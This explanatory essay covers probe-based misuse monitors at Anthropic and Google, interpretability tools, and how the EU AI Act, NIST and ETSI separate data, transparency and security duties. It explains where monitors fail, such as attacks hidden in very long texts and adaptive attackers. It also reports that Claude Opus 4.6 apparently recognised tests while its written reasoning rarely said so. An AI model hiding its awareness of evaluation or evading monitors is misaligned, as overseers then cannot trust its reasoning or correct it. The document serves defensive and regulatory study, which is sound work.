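In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained probes to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their labels covered whole conversations, but the probe had to classify each conversation while the model was still writing. If a harmful conversation and a harmless one had the same innocent opening, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that opening a 50 per cent probability of harm, because half the examples that begin that way are labelled "harmful".

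The researchers therefore gave each position t in the text a share of the loss equal to

exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ),

where zₜ is the probe's score there, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum covers every position s. If a harmful conversation has just two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the first gets 0.2 per cent of the loss and the second 99.8 per cent. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless conversation, a single high score takes most of the loss, so training punishes false alarms heavily. The averaging keeps one odd token from setting off the alarm.

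### Probes in commercial systems

Anthropic's first version of these safeguards used separate language models as monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that these monitors raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the assistant by 23.7 per cent. In the newer system, a probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the final decision combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three that had no probe. They measured computation relative to the oldest of the three, and counted an attack as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

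| System | Computation | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One monitor for whole conversations | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small monitor, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a monitor | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The probe saves a lot of computation, and the evidence for this is strong. In a month-long trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the more computationally demanding classifier. The evidence on security is weaker because the last three rows are based on only two, five and one serious failures, and one more successful attack on the newest system would have doubled its rate.

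At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the system would block 500 of every million requests. If only ten of the million were real attempts to make a weapon, at least 490 of the blocked requests would be innocent. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, which would affect chemists and biologists.

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a simple probe that averages its score over every token almost always missed an attack inside a very long text. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 900,000 score zero, the average is 0.0006.

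Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem of false alarms on long texts. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would cause one 59 per cent of the time. Two of the probes that worked this way raised false alarms on 44 and 82 per cent of long harmless texts. As a compromise, the researchers averaged the scores over ten tokens at a time and took the highest average. The table compares this method with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to look for attacks.

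| | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long ordinary requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long requests | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Long conversations | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
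| Disguised requests | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The improved probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Its false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent on ordinary requests would still be too high for a service that refused everything the probe flagged. As at Anthropic, combining a probe with a language model worked best. The probe decided the clear cases and sent about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they had a lower overall error than either had alone, although the margins of error were wide. Monitors of internal activity can also be attacked, and Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to them.

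### Looking for problems without examples

A probe detects only the kind of thing its developers had examples of. It does not protect against a backdoor that no feasible test can detect, or against bad behaviour that nobody thought to label. Researchers therefore want a tool that can describe a model's activity without anyone specifying in advance what to look for.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an interpretability tool that Anthropic built from two networks. One network describes a piece of internal activity in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activity matches the original, and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description may still be wrong. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated more than 5 per cent of the time that the model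 had recognised a test. In most of the evaluations, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this.

Such tools have changed what interpretability researchers work on. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) described a shift at Google DeepMind from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely, but now prioritises work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

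Developers have relied on reading what models write while they reason, but newer models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that turn their internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

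## How standards and laws separate the three requirements

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate requirements for data, transparency and security. A US framework and a European technical standard divide the subject differently, but both also treat security as a separate requirement.

### Three articles of one law

Many of the AI Act's duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as some medical devices and systems that identify people remotely by their faces. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is the deployer.

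The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system. The provider has to know where the data came from, look for harmful biases and identify gaps, but the article does not mention tampering. A provider who made these checks on the Hewlett-Packard spam collection would have noticed that all the good mail came from one company.

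The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but needs to include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". This is weaker than requiring interpretability, so a provider could probably comply with a neural network whose internal workings nobody understands, as long as the deployer, such as a hospital, knows what a score of 0.8 means and when to distrust it.

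Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with separate paragraphs for accidents and attacks. In the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Which paragraph applies therefore depends largely on whether the failure would remain if nobody were trying to cause it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes, and notes that either kind can affect the model, its inputs or its training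 data.

Paragraph 5 sets no maximum robust error and specifies no threat model. It requires measures against these attacks "where appropriate", so what a provider must do depends largely on its own judgement and on whoever checks that judgement. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph that sets out this duty does not mention cybersecurity by name.

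The phrase "third parties" also leaves out a bank that builds a biased loan model and disguises it from LIME, since the bank is not an outsider attacking the system. Other rules, such as the checks for bias in Article 10, would have to cover this case.

### When the duties apply

None of the three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to take effect for many of these systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the main reasons for the delay.

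The amendments did not change Articles 13 and 15 and changed little in Article 10. They added a new Article 4a and moved into it a permission to use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias. Providers who use this permission must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

A model already on sale before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. This exemption makes more sense for ordinary faults than for attacks, because people can invent new attacks on an unchanged model. A provider who redesigned a model to resist a new attack might lose the exemption, which gives providers some reason to leave a vulnerable model as it is.

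Another change concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's requirements will count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers that part. This condition matters because adversarial examples can fool a model even when the product's software is well protected.

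The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough to justify limiting some of the AI Act's duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could affect medical devices both by simplifying the law on them and by amending the AI Act's list of product laws.

### How NIST and ETSI divide the subject

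NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "valid and reliable", "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable". NIST is updating the framework.

NIST does not list data as a separate characteristic of trustworthy AI. Unrepresentative data affects validity, because the model may generalise poorly, and also fairness. NIST places robustness, the ability to keep performing well in varied circumstances, under "valid and reliable". It places adversarial examples, poisoning and the theft of models or training data under "secure and resilient".

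*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, from the European standards organisation ETSI, covers only security. Its 13 principles cover a system's life cycle from design to disposal. The current version, EN 304 223 V2.1.1, dates from December 2025. The table shows roughly where each text deals with each problem.

| Problem | AI Act | NIST | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Article 10 | Valid and reliable; fair | Not a main subject |
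| Outputs that people cannot interpret | Article 13 | Explainable and interpretable | A recommendation |
| Faults and unfamiliar conditions | Article 15, paragraph 4 | Valid and reliable; resilient | A requirement |
| Attacks | Article 15, paragraph 5 | Secure and resilient | The main subject |

ETSI's standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers *shall* design systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They *should* make outputs easy for people to assess, for example by making them explainable. They also *should* monitor a system's internal states where this would help against attacks, as Anthropic and Google do with probes. ETSI treats interpretability as an aid to security, but a developer could meet every requirement without it.

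The standard assumes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to record where public training data came from and how they obtained it. It recommends keeping the web address of each page and the time of collection. If someone later reports that an attacker had altered a site, the developer can check whether the model trained on it. The record also lets the developer find the documents to leave out when retraining, though it does not prevent the attack.

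### A classifier for photographs of moles

Suppose a company sells a neural network that examines photographs of moles, sent in from patients' phones, for signs of skin cancer, and a hospital uses the results to decide who gets an urgent appointment. According to VPH Institute's *News from the Medical Device Coordination Group*, a summary of official guidance, a medical device that contains AI can count as high-risk if medical-device law requires a conformity assessment, a check that the device meets legal requirements. If this network is high-risk, that assessment must also cover the AI Act's duties.

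For Article 10, the company could show that its photographs came from many clinics and cover the skin colours, ages and phone cameras of the hospital's patients, and that biopsies confirmed the labels. It would also have to identify any gaps, such as too few photographs of rare cancers, and explain how to address them.

To comply with Article 13, it would give the hospital instructions that state the network's accuracy, overall and, when appropriate, for particular groups of patients, and warn of conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as poor lighting. It might also supply a saliency map with each answer. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explanation methods among the ways to meet several parts of the article.

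The evidence for Article 15 comes from tests of the finished system. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists documented error rates, reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions, and cybersecurity tests as evidence. The company could use blurred and badly lit photographs to test for ordinary faults. To test security, it would need people to attack the network with full knowledge of its defences and check whether an outsider could have altered the training photographs or the weights.

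Now suppose the company has excellent data and clear instructions but has never trained the network to resist attacks. The hospital receives 1,000 photographs a week, 40 of which show cancers. The network marks 36 of the cancers and 48 of the 960 harmless moles as urgent. The hospital has 90 urgent appointments, so it can see all 84 patients.

Then someone releases a free app that alters a photograph slightly so that the network marks it as urgent. This is plausible, since attacks can fool an undefended image network every time. If 100 people with harmless moles use the app to be seen sooner, and it always works, the number of urgent cases rises to

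36 + 100 + 43 = 179,

where 43 is the usual 5 per cent of the other 860 harmless moles. The hospital can see only about half of these patients that week. If its staff cannot tell which photographs people have altered, about 18 patients whose cancers the network correctly spotted will have to wait.

The company's data records would not have revealed this weakness, because the training photographs were representative and correctly labelled. Article 13 would do more to reveal it, because the instructions must state the level of cybersecurity that the company has tested. But the company could meet that duty by reporting that altered photographs fool the network. The hospital would then know about the weakness, but the app would still work.

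The other two duties can also fail on their own. A network that resists attacks and reads photographs accurately may come with no guidance on what its scores mean, so doctors misuse it. Another company may provide good instructions and strong defences but train its network only on photographs of pale skin. Accuracy tests could miss that problem if the test photographs have the same gap, which is why Article 10 covers test data as well as training data. Meeting one duty does not satisfy another, but the evidence for one often depends on the evidence for another.

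### When one duty works against another

A company that handles the duties separately may overlook conflicts between them. Article 13 requires the instructions to mention known circumstances that could affect the system's cybersecurity. If the company writes that faint diagonal stripes make the network report a cancer, the hospital can watch for them, but anyone else who obtains the instructions learns how to trigger that result. Saliency maps can also help an attacker, because explanations based on gradients make a model easier to copy. To meet Article 10, the company may need photographs from more clinics to cover more kinds of skin and camera, and each additional supplier is another possible source of poisoned data.

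The AI Act addresses such conflicts in general terms. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, on risk management, providers must consider the "effects and possible interaction" of the requirements and find an appropriate balance between them. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. The article does not rank the duties or set out a method for choosing between them. Article 13 allows some compromise because it requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency".

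NIST warns more directly that organisations cannot make a system trustworthy by addressing its characteristics one at a time. In its examples, making a model more interpretable may reduce privacy, accuracy may conflict with interpretability or robustness, and methods that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data is scarce. NIST does not list a trade-off between security and explainability, but it notes that a transparent system is not necessarily secure and that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. It leaves organisations to settle each trade-off according to the circumstances and to justify their choice openly.

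ETSI gives more practical instructions, but they can conflict. It requires protection against attacks through a model's online interface, for example by limiting the number of queries, and recommends checking that the model's outputs do not let users reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data. Developers who find a threat they cannot remove must tell the organisation that runs the system, which must tell its users. ETSI recommends that these warnings describe the risk in detail. At the hospital, the users include the patients who send in photographs, so the hospital would have to warn them about altered pictures, even though some of them might want to use one. The standard does not explain how to balance the warning against the risk of helping an attacker.

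The company could give the hospital a useful warning without including instructions for the attack. It could say that altered photographs can cause false alarms, advise the hospital to have patients photograph their moles within its own app, and suggest that staff investigate any sudden rise in urgent cases. It could give the exact pattern only to the assessor. The warning would help the hospital much more than it would help an attacker, but the pattern might not stay secret, because someone with a copy of the network could find it by following the gradient.

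The duties may conflict, which is a good reason to assess them together but not to merge them into one. If the company adds saliency maps and gives the system a single trustworthiness score, the gain in transparency could hide a loss of security. To notice the loss, the company would also have to measure how many queries a thief needs to copy the network with and without the maps.
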